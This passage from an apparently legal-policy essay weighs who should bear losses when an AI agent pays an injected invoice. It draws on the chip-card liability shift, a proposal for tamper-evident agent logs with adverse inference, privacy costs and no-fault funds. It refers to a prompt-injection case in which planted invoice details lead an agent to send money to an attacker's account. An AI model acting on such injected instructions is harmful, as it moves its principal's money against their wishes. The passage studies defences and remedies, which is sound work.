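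Wagman's example is the liability shift that accompanied chip cards. Whichever side had not adopted chip technology bore certain losses from counterfeit cards. If a bank had issued a chip card but the shop still read the magnetic stripe, the loss moved to the shop's side. This gave shops a strong reason to buy new terminals.

A similar rule for agents might make the operator pay if its agent could send money to a new account without asking, and the bank pay if it ignored a limit in a signed mandate. But the two situations differ in ways that would make this harder:

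| | Counterfeit card | Injected invoice payment |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's part | Did not make or authorise the payment | Gave the agent authority to pay |
| Safer method | A chip, which the industry had agreed on | Several designs, with no agreed standard |
| Proof that a company used it | Data from the transaction | Mostly the operator's own logs |
| Who sets the rules | A card network that banks and shops have joined | Payment law and separate contracts |

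Wagman doubts that the companies writing standards for agents will agree on liability, because each would prefer the loss to fall on another. The chip rules suggest that an industry can settle liability when one body can impose terms on both sides. No single body yet has that power over banks, agent providers and model developers, so lawmakers or regulators may have to set the rule.

### Making missing records count against a company

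Another approach is to tie liability to evidence. Yao proposes that whichever developer or deployer controls an agent's logging should have to preserve tamper-evident records of prompts, tool calls, approvals and permissions. If records are missing or selective, a court could assume that the missing evidence would have harmed the company's case (an adverse inference). It could also shift the burden of proof, requiring the company to disprove the customer's account.

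If this rule applied to instruction provenance, a provider that could have recorded where the account number came from but did not would have to prove that the owner supplied it. Without such a rule, a provider that holds most of the evidence could benefit from keeping less of it.

He et al., who described China's identity system for agents, argue that a victim has a legal remedy only if the action can be reliably traced to a specific legal person. In the invoice case, the payment would be traced to the microbusiness, which is the victim, so an identity record alone would not be enough.

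In the earlier example of 50 disputes, ten owners are lying and £940 is at stake in each dispute. If the provider must refund every payment that it can't show the owner chose, it pays £47,000 without records. With good records it pays £37,600, so it is worth spending up to £9,400 on them. A drawback of the rule is that dishonest owners also get refunds until the provider has those records.

Privacy is a serious objection, as it is to any full record of what an agent reads. He et al. point out that more detailed records make it easier to attribute an action but also to link an agent's activities over time. They describe records that could be kept for each session, each call or each message. A rule covering only payment calls and the sources of the payment details would expose much less than one covering everything the agent read.

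Small providers would also find it harder to comply. If a suitable logging system cost £50,000 a year to run, a provider with 10,000 customers would pay £5 per customer, while one with 100 would pay £500, well above the £188 expected loss in the earlier example. *Delegation Rights* suggests that high-risk providers might also need insurance or a bond, which would help victims collect their money but make compliance even harder for small providers.

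The presumption could also work against the person it was meant to protect. If the microbusiness owner installed an open-source agent such as OpenClaw on an office computer, the owner would control the logs. Under Yao's rule, missing records would count against the owner, who may never have known that the software could keep them. It would be fairer to limit the presumption to companies that supply agents commercially, and to have developers of open-source agents switch on a standard payment log by default.

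Complete records could also show that the owner, the provider and the bank had all taken reasonable care. The presumption would then favour nobody, and the money would still be gone. Yao accepts that identifying the liable party does not ensure that victims are compensated, and suggests strict liability, compulsory insurance or a no-fault fund for cases where that party cannot pay. A no-fault fund could repay the microbusiness without proof of who was at fault.
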